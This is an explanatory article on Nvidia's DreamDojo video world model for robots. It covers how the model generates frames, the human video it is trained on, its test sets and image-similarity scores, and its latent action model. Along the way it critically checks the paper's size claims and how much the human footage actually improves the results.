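# DreamDojo: Nvidia's open world model for robots

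## What DreamDojo is and why robots need a simulator

DreamDojo is a video model for robotics that Nvidia released in February 2026 with researchers from eight universities. It takes one image from a robot's camera and a list of motor commands, and generates a short video of what the camera would record if the robot carried out the commands. Suppose the image shows a banana on a table. If the commands lower the robot's right hand onto the banana and close the fingers, the video should show the hand holding the banana. If the commands stop the hand ten centimetres short, the banana should stay where it is.

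Most robot simulators use a physics engine, software that computes motion from hand-written equations and 3D models. DreamDojo has neither. It learned whatever it can reproduce of gravity or friction from video, first about 44,000 hours of people doing daily tasks, then a much smaller set of recordings from the robot being simulated. In *DreamDojo*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the result a "foundation world model", using "world model" in a fairly strict sense.

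A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. In symbols:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the current state, $a_t$ is the robot's action, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state a moment later. The sign $\sim$ means "is drawn from", and the dot stands for every state that might come next. Given the current state and action, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next states and draws one according to those probabilities. It needs probabilities because its information about the current state is rarely enough to determine what happens next. A pushed bottle, for example, may slide or tip over, depending on how full it is.

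In DreamDojo, the states are video frames. They are incomplete, since a frame doesn't show how much a box weighs or what is behind it. Once adapted to a robot, the model takes one frame and 12 actions and generates the next 12 frames as a batch, which is a little over a second of video at roughly ten frames per second. For longer videos, it starts each new batch from the last frame of the previous one.

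*World Model for Robot Learning*, a survey by Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), says a world model must predict how the future changes with the robot's actions, in a way that helps the robot decide what to do. Continuing a video plausibly, which plenty of software can do, isn't enough. A video generator that puts the banana in the robot's hand whether or not the hand reached it is useless for robotics, however good the footage looks.

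A policy is the program that decides a robot's next motor commands from what its sensors show. It can run in a loop with a world model, which generates the next image from the current image and an action. The policy looks at a frame and issues commands, the world model generates the frames that result, and the policy looks at those. A rollout is a sequence of actions and their outcomes, whether a real robot or a model produced it. An embodiment is a particular robot body with its own joints, hands and cameras. Gao and colleagues show DreamDojo on four embodiments: the humanoids GR-1, from Fourier, and G1, from Unitree, and two robots called AgiBot and YAM. Commands for one embodiment don't work on another, because the joints differ in number and arrangement.

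### What trials on real robots cost

Developers have to run a policy many times to tell how good it is. When Gao and colleagues tested policies that pack fruit into a bag, they set up 20 arrangements of fruit and let the robot work on each for about 80 seconds. That is close to 27 minutes of motion for one version of one policy, not counting the time someone spends putting the fruit back on the table. Training a policy produces many versions, and developers want to know which is best.

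Resetting affects accuracy as well as time. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, point out that each real trial needs a manual reset and careful control of where the objects start. *DeltaWorld* (2026) adds that starting conditions are hard to control strictly across experiments. If one policy gets a slightly easier starting arrangement than another, the comparison is unfair, and the error may go unnoticed.

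Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error, needs trials constantly, while evaluation is only occasional. *World-Gymnast* (2026) notes that every update that depends on hardware takes operator time, can cause wear and tear, and poses a safety risk. These problems are worst at the start, when the policy fails often. Jim Fan, who directs AI research at Nvidia and is one of DreamDojo's project leads, names similar problems (time, wear, safety and resets) in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, where he also calls the model "Simulation 2.0".

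Many developers avoid trial and error by having the policy imitate demonstrations. These mostly come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the motor commands. According to Radical Talks, an investment firm's summary of a talk by Fan, even under ideal conditions a robot rarely yields more than a few hours of usable data per day. At four hours a day, one robot would need about 30 years to match the length of DreamDojo's human video. A policy that sees only demonstrations also can't easily learn from failures, as Hou and colleagues note.

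A simulator can do this work without a physical robot. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) re-ran a real-world benchmark for eight policies inside their own video world model. They generated 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each, equivalent to about 35 hours of robot motion, using 100 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. The simulator therefore needed more computing time than a robot would have spent moving. But chips can run in parallel, nobody has to tidy the table between rollouts, and no real glass breaks when the simulated robot drops one.

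Physics engines offer those savings too. But according to Jeon and colleagues, engineers must first build the objects and rooms in software, and behaviour in the engine still differs from reality. A learned video model doesn't require engineers to build the scene, but it may not get the physics right, and the savings are useful only where the generated outcome matches the real one.

### How the model generates a frame

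DreamDojo starts from Cosmos-Predict2.5, an Nvidia video generator that uses latent video diffusion. "Latent" means that it works on compressed video. A separate network, the tokenizer, compresses video into an array of numbers, with one latent frame for every four frames of video. "Diffusion" means that it generates video by removing noise step by step. To make a new clip, the program fills a latent array with random numbers. The main network takes this noise, the starting image and the actions, and estimates how the numbers should change to look more like a compressed real video. The program changes them slightly in that direction and runs the network again. The full version of DreamDojo takes 35 of these steps, and then the tokenizer converts the array into video frames.

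The network learns its estimates from real clips that the training program has spoiled on purpose. Take a compressed clip $x$, an array of noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and a noise level $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The program mixes them:

$$x_\tau = \tau\epsilon + (1-\tau)x$$

The network receives only the mixture, the noise level and the conditions (for DreamDojo, the starting image and the actions), and must predict the difference $v = \epsilon - x$. Training reduces the squared error between its prediction and the true difference. This method is called flow matching. If the prediction were exactly right, subtracting $\tau v$ from the mixture would recover $x$ in a single step. With heavy noise it can't be exactly right, because many different clips could have produced the same mixture, and the squared error pushes the network towards their average, which is a blur. The program therefore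 removes the noise in small steps, each of which narrows down the clips that still fit.

Cosmos-Predict2.5 takes text and images as conditions, and a robot's motor commands are neither. Three stages of training turn it into DreamDojo:

1. Pretraining uses the human video, with latent actions (short vectors that a separate model infers from two consecutive frames) standing in for the motor commands that such video lacks.
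2. Post-training continues on recordings of one robot with its real motor commands.
3. Distillation trains a fast student model to imitate the slower one, and cuts the 35 steps to 4.

The model comes in two sizes, 2B and 14B, named for their roughly 2 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The speed usually quoted for DreamDojo applies only to the distilled 2B model. Gao and colleagues measured it at 10.81 frames per second on a single H100, compared with 2.72 for the model it imitates. They sample the robot recordings at about ten frames per second, so 10.81 is just fast enough for real time. The abstract of *DreamDojo* on the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website gives 10.93 instead, a difference of about one percent.

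### Release and authors

Gao and colleagues submitted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 6 February 2026, and a project page with sample videos was online by 9 February. VentureBeat reported that month that Nvidia had "released" DreamDojo, when the code had been promised but had no release date. On 18 February, Gao and colleagues published the code for pretraining and post-training, the weights for both model sizes, the post-training data for the GR-1 robot and the evaluation sets. They did not include the code for distillation and teleoperation, which they still listed as planned in March. People could therefore use the February code to train and run the slow model, but they had no official code for making the fast one.

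ICML accepted the paper for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul and made it a spotlight, a distinction for a minority of accepted papers. According to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the conference accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions, a bit more than one in four. The conference website also has a poster page for the same paper, with "Real-Time" in the title where the preprint has "Generalist".

The paper has 30 authors from nine institutions: Nvidia, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), UC Berkeley, the University of Washington, Stanford, KAIST in South Korea, the University of Toronto, UC San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin. Shenyuan Gao and William Liang share first authorship. Yuke Zhu, Joel Jang and Jim Fan led the project. All three work at Nvidia, and Zhu is also at UT Austin. Since 25 of the 30 authors list Nvidia as an affiliation, DreamDojo can fairly be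 called an Nvidia project with academic partners.

### The gap in earlier robot world models

By early 2026, researchers had built good video world models for games and driving, and several for robot arms. Gao and colleagues argue that progress had mostly been limited to simple controls. A game player presses one of a few buttons, but a robot with two arms and two hands needs many continuous numbers at every moment, and small differences in them determine whether a finger touches a cup or misses it.

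DreamDojo attributes earlier world models' trouble with new objects and settings mostly to their data. Robot recordings are expensive, so the collections are narrow. RT-1, a dataset behind two earlier world models, has 900 hours of recordings but only 8 skills in 2 scenes. DROID covers 564 scenes, the most of any robot dataset in the paper's comparison. A model that has seen a few dozen kinds of object on a few hundred tables has little basis for predicting what will happen to a new object on a new table.

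The recordings also contain too few failures. Nearly all come from skilled operators doing a task properly, so a hand that moves towards a cup almost always ends up holding it. A model can do well on such data by predicting what usually happens next, with little regard for the exact commands. The weakness shows when the model is given a counterfactual action, meaning one unlike those in the demonstrations, such as reaching for an object and missing. Gao and colleagues describe existing models as "often unresponsive" to these. This is a serious flaw in a simulator, because an untrained or half-trained policy often misses, and people run the simulator to find those failures.

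The diagnosis is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not test it on the earlier robot world models. Their experiments compare DreamDojo with Cosmos-Predict2.5 after post-training on the same robot data, and with variants of their own design. These comparisons show what the human video adds to one video generator, but not how the older systems would have done on the same tests.

Wang and colleagues used another way to vary the actions, while keeping to robot data. For a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, they had a script produce 10,000 episodes of random interaction, so the training data included misses and clumsy pushes from the start. This addresses the excess of successful attempts in the data, but only for tasks and objects someone has set up.

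Gao and colleagues also wanted varied data, and teleoperation makes every additional robot trajectory expensive. But people can film themselves handling thousands of different objects during an ordinary day. DreamDojo is built on the assumption that the physics in these videos also applies to robots, since a cup slides, tips and spills in much the same way whether a human hand or a robot's gripper pushes it.

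## The human video it learns from and the tests built to match it

DreamDojo learns from 44,711 hours of human video, 98 percent of which is a single collection that Nvidia crowdsourced. The rest is a small set of laboratory recordings and a public dataset from Apple. Both include precise records of people's hand movements, and they matter more in the experiments than their length would suggest.

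### Where the footage comes from

The laboratory set, In-lab, has 55 hours of video. Gao and colleagues filmed it at tables in their laboratory, mainly to check their design choices. The people in it wore Manus gloves and Vive trackers, which measure hand and finger positions. Software can convert these measurements into the approximate motor commands a GR-1 humanoid would need to make the same movements. In-lab covers 35 skills in one scene and includes some objects and actions missing from the GR-1's own training recordings.

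*EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is Apple's dataset of 829 hours of video of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces, dealing cards and slotting in batteries, while wearing a Vision Pro headset. The headset films roughly what the wearer sees and tracks 25 joints in each hand, 30 times a second. Many tasks come in reversible pairs, such as plugging in a charger and then unplugging it, which leaves the table ready for the next attempt. Hoque and colleagues wanted variety in what hands do, and they acknowledge that the backgrounds vary little.

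The two papers give different counts of the recordings in EgoDex. Hoque and colleagues count 338,000 demonstrations, or about nine seconds each, while Gao and colleagues list 30,000, or about 100 seconds each. Gao and colleagues may have counted longer stretches of video or dropped a digit. Both papers give the same number of hours, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the total.

The crowdsourced collection is called DreamDojo-HV, for "human videos". It has 43,827 hours of video in about 1.135 million clips, averaging a little over two minutes each. People filmed themselves in homes, factories, shops, schools and offices, often walking around as they worked. Most clips contain several steps, and the skills go well beyond picking things up and putting them down. Each clip has a short text describing the task, but pretraining leaves the video generator's text input empty. The collection has no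 glove or joint-tracking data, so DreamDojo needs latent actions.

Gao and colleagues sample clips from In-lab, EgoDex and DreamDojo-HV in the ratio 1:2:10, so In-lab supplies about 8 percent of the clips, EgoDex 15 percent and DreamDojo-HV 77 percent. Sampling in proportion to hours would draw only about one clip in 800 from In-lab. Under the chosen ratio, an hour of In-lab footage gets about 80 times as much use as an hour of DreamDojo-HV. Gao and colleagues don't explain the ratio, but it keeps the carefully recorded footage from being a tiny share of the training clips.

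### Checking the size claims

Gao and colleagues compare their footage with seven datasets used for earlier world models. Six are robot recordings, and Nymeria is first-person video of people. A dash means they give no figure.

| Dataset | Who acts | Hours | Recordings | Skills | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Robot | 900 | 130,000 | 8 | 2 |
| BridgeData V2 | Robot | 130 | 60,100 | 13 | 24 |
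| Language-Table | Robot | 2,700 | 442,000 | – | – |
| RoboNet | Robot | – | 162,000 | – | 10 |
| DROID | Robot | 350 | 76,000 | 86 | 564 |
| AgiBot-World | Robot | 2,900 | 1,000,000 | 87 | 106 |
| Nymeria | Human | 300 | 1,200 | – | 50 |
| In-lab | Human | 55 | 13,900 | 35 | 1 |
| EgoDex | Human | 829 | 30,000 | 194 | 5 |
| DreamDojo-HV | Human | 43,827 | 1,135,000 | 6,015 | 1,135,000 |

They conclude from these figures that their data has 15 times the duration, 96 times the skills and 2,000 times the scenes of the largest previous dataset for world models. The project page repeats all three ratios.

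The duration is right. AgiBot-World has 2,900 hours, and 44,711 divided by 2,900 is 15.4.

The scene ratio is very misleading because it divides 1,135,000, the number of clips, by DROID's 564 scenes. Ten clips filmed in one kitchen therefore count as ten scenes. DROID's figure doesn't count each recording as a separate scene. *Ctrl-World*, a robot world model trained on DROID, also gives 564 scenes for tens of thousands of recordings. In their text, Gao and colleagues say the mixture has "more than 9,869 unique scenes", which is still about 17 times as many as DROID.

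Even 9,869 may not be an exact count of the scenes in this footage. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), another Nvidia paper from the same month, gives the same numbers of scenes, tasks and objects (9,869, 6,015 and 43,237) for a 20,854-hour mixture. The two projects probably share footage. If the count comes from the smaller mixture, the larger one could contain more scenes, which would explain the "more than".

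The skill ratio of 96 doesn't match the table, where dividing 6,015 by AgiBot-World's 87 gives 69. The 6,015 is also only an estimate, which a GPT language model made from text descriptions of the clips. The same number appears in the text as a count of "tasks", and it's unclear how a task in one dataset compares with a skill in another. A language model that treats "wash a cup" and "wash a plate" as different skills will count a lot of them. DreamDojo-HV surely covers many more activities than any robot dataset in the table, but neither 96 nor 69 is a good measure of how many more.

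### Consent, privacy and larger collections

First-person video from homes and workplaces can capture relatives, colleagues, screens and letters. Gao and colleagues say they crowdsourced DreamDojo-HV, but give very little other detail about how they collected it. They don't say who the contributors were, what they agreed to, what they were paid, or whether anyone blurred bystanders' faces. The model card that accompanies the weights doesn't cover these points either. Nvidia may have obtained consent from everyone involved, but outsiders can't tell.

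Other collectors have published more about consent and privacy. According to the documentation for Humaid's *EgoViz-120* (2026), a 120-hour set of first-person video, trained operators wore the cameras and consented to recording and public release. The company also ran automatic face blurring on all the footage. Such steps were more pressing for Humaid because it was publishing the video, whereas Nvidia did not include DreamDojo-HV in its February release.

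*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, May 2026) describes a collection of a million hours of human video, more than 20 times DreamDojo's total. Much of it was found through keyword searches of video platforms and the web, and it mixes first-person video with footage from an outside camera. The process includes a privacy review, but people who upload a video have not thereby agreed to its use in training robots.

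Deng and Zhou also tested whether such video can replace robot recordings. They took a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text) and trained one copy further on 1,000 hours of first-person video and another on 100 hours of robot data. They then trained both copies in the same way as robot policies. The two had similar prediction errors, with the human-video version slightly ahead on some groups of tasks. This is encouraging for DreamDojo's approach, but the test measured errors on recorded data, not how often a robot completes a task.

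*Egocentric-100K* is more like DreamDojo-HV, with 100,405 hours of first-person video of manual labour. If it was already available in February 2026, Gao and colleagues were wrong to call theirs the largest egocentric human video dataset to date. They also make a narrower claim, which the conference abstract repeats, that theirs is the largest video dataset for pretraining a world model. A larger dataset would contradict that claim only if someone had already used it to pretrain a world model.

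### Six test sets

To find out whether the human video helps, Gao and colleagues made six test sets of videos showing the GR-1 robot doing things that its own training recordings don't contain.

In-lab Eval, EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval each correspond to one of the human video collections. For each test, the researchers found objects like those in the videos and had the GR-1 robot do the same things with them. Counterfactual Eval tests counterfactual actions instead of new objects, including misses and pats on a toy.

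The other two sets, EgoDex-novel Eval and DreamDojo-HV-novel Eval, have 25 samples each and put the robot in new surroundings. Gao and colleagues made them by using Google's image editor, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, to replace the backgrounds in EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval with ones typical of the human footage. Volunteers judged the model's output because there is no real video of the GR-1 in these edited scenes to compare it with frame by frame.

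Gao and colleagues describe these tests as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, but they differ only from the robot recordings. The researchers deliberately modelled them on the human video. The tests therefore measure whether DreamDojo can transfer what it learned from a human hand handling an object to a robot hand handling a similar one. This is sensible, since the whole project depends on that transfer. But the tests favour models trained on the human video, and they barely test performance on objects that appear in neither the human nor the robot data. Someone who wants to simulate a robot in a chemistry laboratory, for example, would need a different test.

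### How the scores work

For the four filmed sets, the model gets the first frame of a real video and the robot's actual motor commands, and generates what follows. Most of the tests use 100 videos of 49 frames, close to five seconds each. The model generates a video of that length in several batches, so mistakes carry over from one to the next. Gao and colleagues chose this setup to make differences between models easier to see. They compare the generated frames with the real ones using three standard measures of image similarity.

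**PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the squared difference between corresponding pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and MSE is the mean squared difference, then

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 10 dB means the squared error is a tenth as large, and 3 dB means it is about half as large.

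**SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images. For patches $x$ and $y$ it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its brightness, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by nearly zero. The final score is the average over all patches, and identical images score 1.

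**LPIPS**, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images by running both through a neural network trained on images and measuring how far apart the network's internal responses are. The measurement uses weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower score is better.

The measures can disagree, most obviously about blur, which squared error favours here as it does in training. A sharp bottle on the wrong side of the picture adds error both where it appears and where it should have appeared. A faint smear on both sides adds less. PSNR therefore tends to favour blurry predictions, while LPIPS tends to penalise them.

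None of the three gives extra weight to the part of the image that matters for robotics. Most of a typical frame is table, wall and robot arm, and the object being handled may cover one or two percent of it. A model can therefore score well even if it wrongly predicts whether the hand picked up the cup, which matters most to a developer.

### What each collection adds

Gao and colleagues then pretrained versions of the model on different mixtures of the footage. Each version had 50,000 steps of pretraining and 25,000 steps of post-training on GR-1 recordings. The baseline is Cosmos-Predict2.5 with the robot post-training but no human video. These are the PSNR scores, with the final DreamDojo models in the last two rows:

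| Human video used | In-lab Eval | EgoDex Eval | DreamDojo-HV Eval | Counterfactual Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 20.576 | 19.952 | 18.274 | 20.472 |
| In-lab | 20.913 | 20.267 | 18.621 | 20.755 |
| In-lab and EgoDex | 20.972 | 20.334 | 18.706 | 20.797 |
| All three | 21.016 | 20.414 | 18.724 | 20.852 |
| All three, final 2B | 21.114 | 20.411 | 18.813 | 20.907 |
| All three, final 14B | 21.413 | 20.525 | 18.924 | 21.087 |

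On In-lab Eval, using all three collections raises PSNR from 20.576 to 21.016. This gain of 0.44 dB multiplies the squared error by $10^{-0.44/10} \approx 0.90$, a reduction of roughly 10 percent. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the typical pixel error falls from about 24 to about 23, a change few people would notice if it were spread evenly over the picture.

The improvement may not be spread evenly across the pixels, though. Mean squared error falls from about 0.0088 to 0.0079, a difference of less than 0.001. A cup in the wrong place could account for all of that, since making one percent of the pixels wrong by 0.3 each adds 0.0009. So a gain of this size could mean slightly better colours everywhere, or that the model now puts the cup in the right place. Gao and colleagues include sample videos in which the pretrained model handles unfamiliar objects more realistically, which favours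 the second explanation, but they selected those samples.

PSNR rises on all four test sets with each added collection. The DreamDojo paper concludes that more diverse data improves both the physics and the response to unfamiliar actions. The consistent rise supports this conclusion, but the sizes of the gains fit it less well. The 55 hours of In-lab footage alone account for 68 to 77 percent of the improvement from all three collections, depending on the test set. In-lab provides most of the gain even on DreamDojo-HV Eval, whose objects come from a different collection.

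Adding the 43,827 hours of DreamDojo-HV helps much less. On the test built to match it, PSNR rises from 18.706 to 18.724, a reduction of about 0.4 percent in squared error, while SSIM and LPIPS get slightly worse. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

This result may understate the value of the big collection, DreamDojo-HV. In these experiments, training drew equally from each collection in the mixture, so DreamDojo-HV supplied only a third of the clips, compared with 77 percent in the final models. Pretraining was also much shorter than the final 140,000 steps, and a varied collection probably needs longer training to show its benefit. In-lab may also have an unfair advantage, if the researchers filmed it in surroundings similar to those of the robot tests. The published comparison doesn't include a version trained on DreamDojo-HV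 alone, which would have helped to isolate its effect. The experiment is decent evidence that some human video helps, but weak evidence that 44,000 hours help much more than a few hundred.

The final models had the longer training and the 1:2:10 sampling. The 2B model beats the baseline in PSNR on all four sets, by 0.44 to 0.54 dB. It does not beat it in SSIM or LPIPS on any of them:

| Measure | Model | In-lab Eval | EgoDex Eval | DreamDojo-HV Eval | Counterfactual Eval |
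|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM (higher is better) | Baseline | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.754 | 0.802 |
| | Final 2B | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.747 | 0.787 |
| | Final 14B | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.793 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | Baseline | 0.222 | 0.219 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| | Final 2B | 0.222 | 0.226 | 0.238 | 0.192 |
| | Final 14B | 0.208 | 0.213 | 0.228 | 0.185 |

The 2B model ties with the baseline on In-lab Eval and is slightly worse on the other three sets. It also has worse SSIM and LPIPS than the shorter-trained version that used all three collections, so something in the final recipe seems to have improved one kind of accuracy at the expense of another. More blur would produce this pattern, but Gao and colleagues don't discuss it. The weaker scores matter because the 2B model is the one they speed up and use for their robot applications.

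The 14B model does better, beating the baseline in PSNR and LPIPS on every set. Its SSIM is better than the baseline's on In-lab Eval, tied on EgoDex Eval and worse on the other two sets. However, a model with seven times as many parameters as the 2B version would probably make better videos anyway. Gao and colleagues list no 14B model trained without human video, so it is unknown how much of the lead comes from the human footage and how much from the model's size.

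## Inferring actions from video that has no action labels

A world model has to learn what each action leads to, but nearly all of DreamDojo's human video has no record of the actions. A clip of a hand picking up a cup doesn't include the commands that moved the fingers, and a robot couldn't use those commands anyway.

The simplest way to use such footage is to give the model the first frame of a clip and train it to generate the rest, with no action as input. Gao and colleagues found that this "action-free" pretraining made later predictions for unfamiliar objects somewhat more plausible. But a single frame of a hand beside a cup fits many continuations. The hand may lift the cup, push it, or reach past it. Without an action as input, the model can only learn which of these people usually do. It isn't trained to generate different videos for different actions.

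Gao and colleagues therefore pretrain with latent actions. Each is a list of 32 numbers that a separate network, the latent action model, infers from the video.

### How the latent action model works

The network has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, which train together:

1. The encoder receives two consecutive frames and outputs 32 numbers.
2. The decoder receives the earlier frame and the 32 numbers, but not the later frame.
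3. The decoder predicts the later frame. The training program compares the prediction with the real frame and adjusts both halves to reduce the error.

Nobody defines an action for the encoder, but its output comes to resemble one because the decoder lacks information about movement. The earlier frame already gives the decoder the colour of the cup and the pattern of the tablecloth, so the 32 numbers in the latent action needn't repeat them. Those numbers also can't hold the whole later frame, which at 320 by 240 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 230,400 numbers, or 7,200 for every number in the latent action.

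The count of 32 isn't a strict limit by itself, because one number with enough decimal places can hold a lot of information. The encoder therefore outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 32 numbers, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The randomness wipes out the finer decimal places. This design is a variational autoencoder, and its training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(\hat a_t\mid f^t,f^{t+1})}\left[\log p_\theta(f^{t+1}\mid \hat a_t,f^t)\right]-\beta\, D_{KL}\left(q_\phi(\hat a_t\mid f^t,f^{t+1})\,\|\,p(\hat a_t)\right)$$

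Here $f^t$ is the earlier frame, $f^{t+1}$ is the later one, and $\hat a_t$ is the latent action. The encoder's distribution over latent actions is $q_\phi$, and the decoder's prediction is $p_\theta$. The first term is high when the decoder predicts the later frame well using a latent action drawn from $q_\phi$.

The second term is a penalty on information. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed reference $p(\hat a_t)$, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ it equals

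$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every pair of frames, the penalty is zero and the decoder receives pure noise. A mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 specifies a value fairly precisely, and the penalty is about 6.3. Training therefore favors precision only where it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

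The factor $\beta$ controls how strongly training limits the information in the latent action. If $\beta$ is too high, the latent action loses details of the movement, and if it is too low, the latent action also encodes scenery. Gao and colleagues chose $10^{-6}$ as a compromise.

DreamDojo's latent action model has 700 million parameters across 24 encoder and 24 decoder blocks. The researchers trained it from scratch for 400,000 steps on the three human video collections and on video from the GR-1, G1, AgiBot and YAM robots. They also thinned out the video frames by a random factor of one to four, which varied the time between successive frames so that the training data included both small and large movements.

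### A person and a robot lifting a cup

Suppose a person in a kitchen raises a red cup by a centimetre between one frame and the next, and a GR-1 robot in a laboratory raises a white mug by the same amount. The two pairs of frames have almost no pixels in common, but in both cases the decoder lacks the same information, that the hand and the object in it moved up a little. If the encoder outputs similar vectors for both, the decoder can handle them in the same way, which makes good use of each vector's 32 numbers.

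This overlap helps the video generator. During pretraining, it receives the kitchen frame with the "up a little" vector and learns that a held cup rises with the hand. In post-training, the robot's real commands replace the vectors, so the model only has to learn which commands correspond to movements it can already generate.

To check for such overlap, Gao and colleagues searched their datasets for frame pairs with the most similar latent actions. The groups they show contain people and robots making the same movement in very different surroundings. They chose which groups to show, so it's unclear how often the matching works this well.

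In the cup example, the rising cup uncovers a patch of worktop that the earlier frame didn't show. Giving the decoder a description of that patch would also reduce its error, because the objective rewards anything that helps predict the later frame, whether or not it relates to the action.

### From a list of actions to continuous vectors

*Genie* (2024) used a latent action model to learn controllable video generation from unlabelled footage. Its latent actions come from a short fixed list, called the codebook. This suits a game, where each entry can become a button, much more than a robot arm, whose movements vary continuously and can combine, as when the arm moves while the wrist turns.

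*AdaWorld* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaced the list of discrete codes with continuous vectors. DreamDojo, which has the same first author, Shenyuan Gao, uses AdaWorld's objective. The AdaWorld experiments compared four versions of a world model: one pretrained without actions, one with optical flow (a map of how each part of the image shifts), one with eight discrete codes like Genie's, and one with continuous latent actions.

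In one test, the models had to copy an action from a video into a new scene without further training. Four volunteers judged 50 pairs of videos from each of two datasets. On LIBERO, which shows a simulated robot, the continuous version succeeded 70.5 percent of the time and the discrete version 3.5 percent. On Something-Something v2, which shows people handling objects, the figures were 61.5 and 21.5 percent.

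The differences were much smaller after brief training on the real controls of four new environments. The continuous version then beat the discrete one by 0.26 to 0.56 dB in PSNR, and the action-free one by 0.74 to 3.24 dB. DreamDojo is always post-trained on real commands, so these results better indicate what it should gain. They suggest that having latent actions matters more than making them continuous.

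Other researchers have also found discrete codes too limited for varied video. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of their model on unfiltered web footage. In one clip, a man walks into view. The continuous versions reproduced him, while the discrete version produced something closer to a moving blob.

The AdaWorld experiments also varied $\beta$. Lowering it made different actions easier to tell apart, but made vectors for the same action in different environments less alike. AdaWorld uses $2\times10^{-4}$, which is 200 times DreamDojo's value. If both projects scale the reconstruction term in the same way, DreamDojo's setting lets its vectors hold more detail but does much less to keep scenery out of them.

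### The case against tracking hands

Software can also estimate hand poses from ordinary video, and a pose is easier to interpret than 32 unlabelled numbers. Gao and colleagues considered one such program, HaMeR, but decided against it. It covers only the hands, so it misses arm movements and walking. It often fails when an object hides the hand or the camera moves, which are both common in first-person video. They also argue that the exact pose of a human hand may be a poor description for a robot whose hand is built differently.

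They didn't test HaMeR, but they did test two kinds of captured hand data as an ideal case. For the In-lab footage, they converted the glove measurements into GR-1 commands. For EgoDex, they converted the headset's tracking into MANO, a standard numerical description of a hand's pose and shape. Training took as many steps as in the comparison of data mixtures, but each pretrained version used only one human collection:

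| Pretraining | In-lab Eval: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | EgoDex Eval: PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.576 | 0.774 | 0.222 | 19.952 | 0.787 | 0.219 |
| Action-free | 20.797 | 0.773 | 0.222 | 19.924 | 0.783 | 0.222 |
| Latent actions | 20.913 | 0.776 | 0.219 | 20.344 | 0.790 | 0.214 |
| Captured hand data | 20.960 | 0.773 | 0.219 | 20.474 | 0.795 | 0.211 |

Latent action labels need no gloves or headset, yet they achieve 88 percent of the PSNR gain from captured data on In-lab Eval and 75 percent on EgoDex Eval.

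The gaps are small, though. Compared with action-free pretraining, latent actions reduce the squared error by about 3 percent on In-lab Eval and 9 percent on EgoDex Eval. Gao and colleagues call the benefit of action-free pretraining marginal. That is true on EgoDex Eval, where it does slightly worse than no pretraining, but on In-lab Eval it delivers about two thirds of the gain from latent actions. The evidence for latent actions is therefore strong on EgoDex Eval and fairly weak on In-lab Eval.

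Gao and colleagues didn't include Counterfactual Eval in this comparison. It would have been the most useful test, because the main reason for adding latent actions is to make the model respond to unusual commands.

The results also weaken Gao and colleagues' argument about the human hand. MANO describes only the human hand, in detail, yet it beats latent actions on all three measures. Latent actions may still be the better choice for DreamDojo-HV, but the reason would be tracking quality rather than the difference between human and robot hands. As they point out, poses from HaMeR would be less accurate than the headset's.

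### What else gets into the vectors

There is good evidence that latent actions encode motion. In *DreamX* (2026), a later video model with latent actions, setting the latent action vectors to zero largely stops the movement and leaves the scene almost unchanged. It is still unclear what latent actions encode besides hand motion.

In the worst case, the encoder would pack the entire later frame into the vector. Garrido and colleagues checked whether their own models did this by splicing unrelated videos together. At the splice, the model could predict the next frame well only if the vector contained the whole new scene. The prediction error at least doubled in every version, so the vectors did not contain the whole next frame.

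Camera motion is a more realistic worry, because the camera in first-person video sits on someone's head. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EgoLAM* that turning the head shifts a cup across the picture much as pushing the cup does, and either shift helps to predict the next frame. They trained eight latent action models on the same footage, mostly first-person video of people. They then warped single frames as if the camera had moved and measured how much the latent action changed. In seven models, the warp changed the latent action at least as much as a real change between frames did, with ratios from 1.00 to 1.60. The ratio was 0.77 for their own model, EgoLAM, which trains with measured wrist motion and receives head motion as a separate input.

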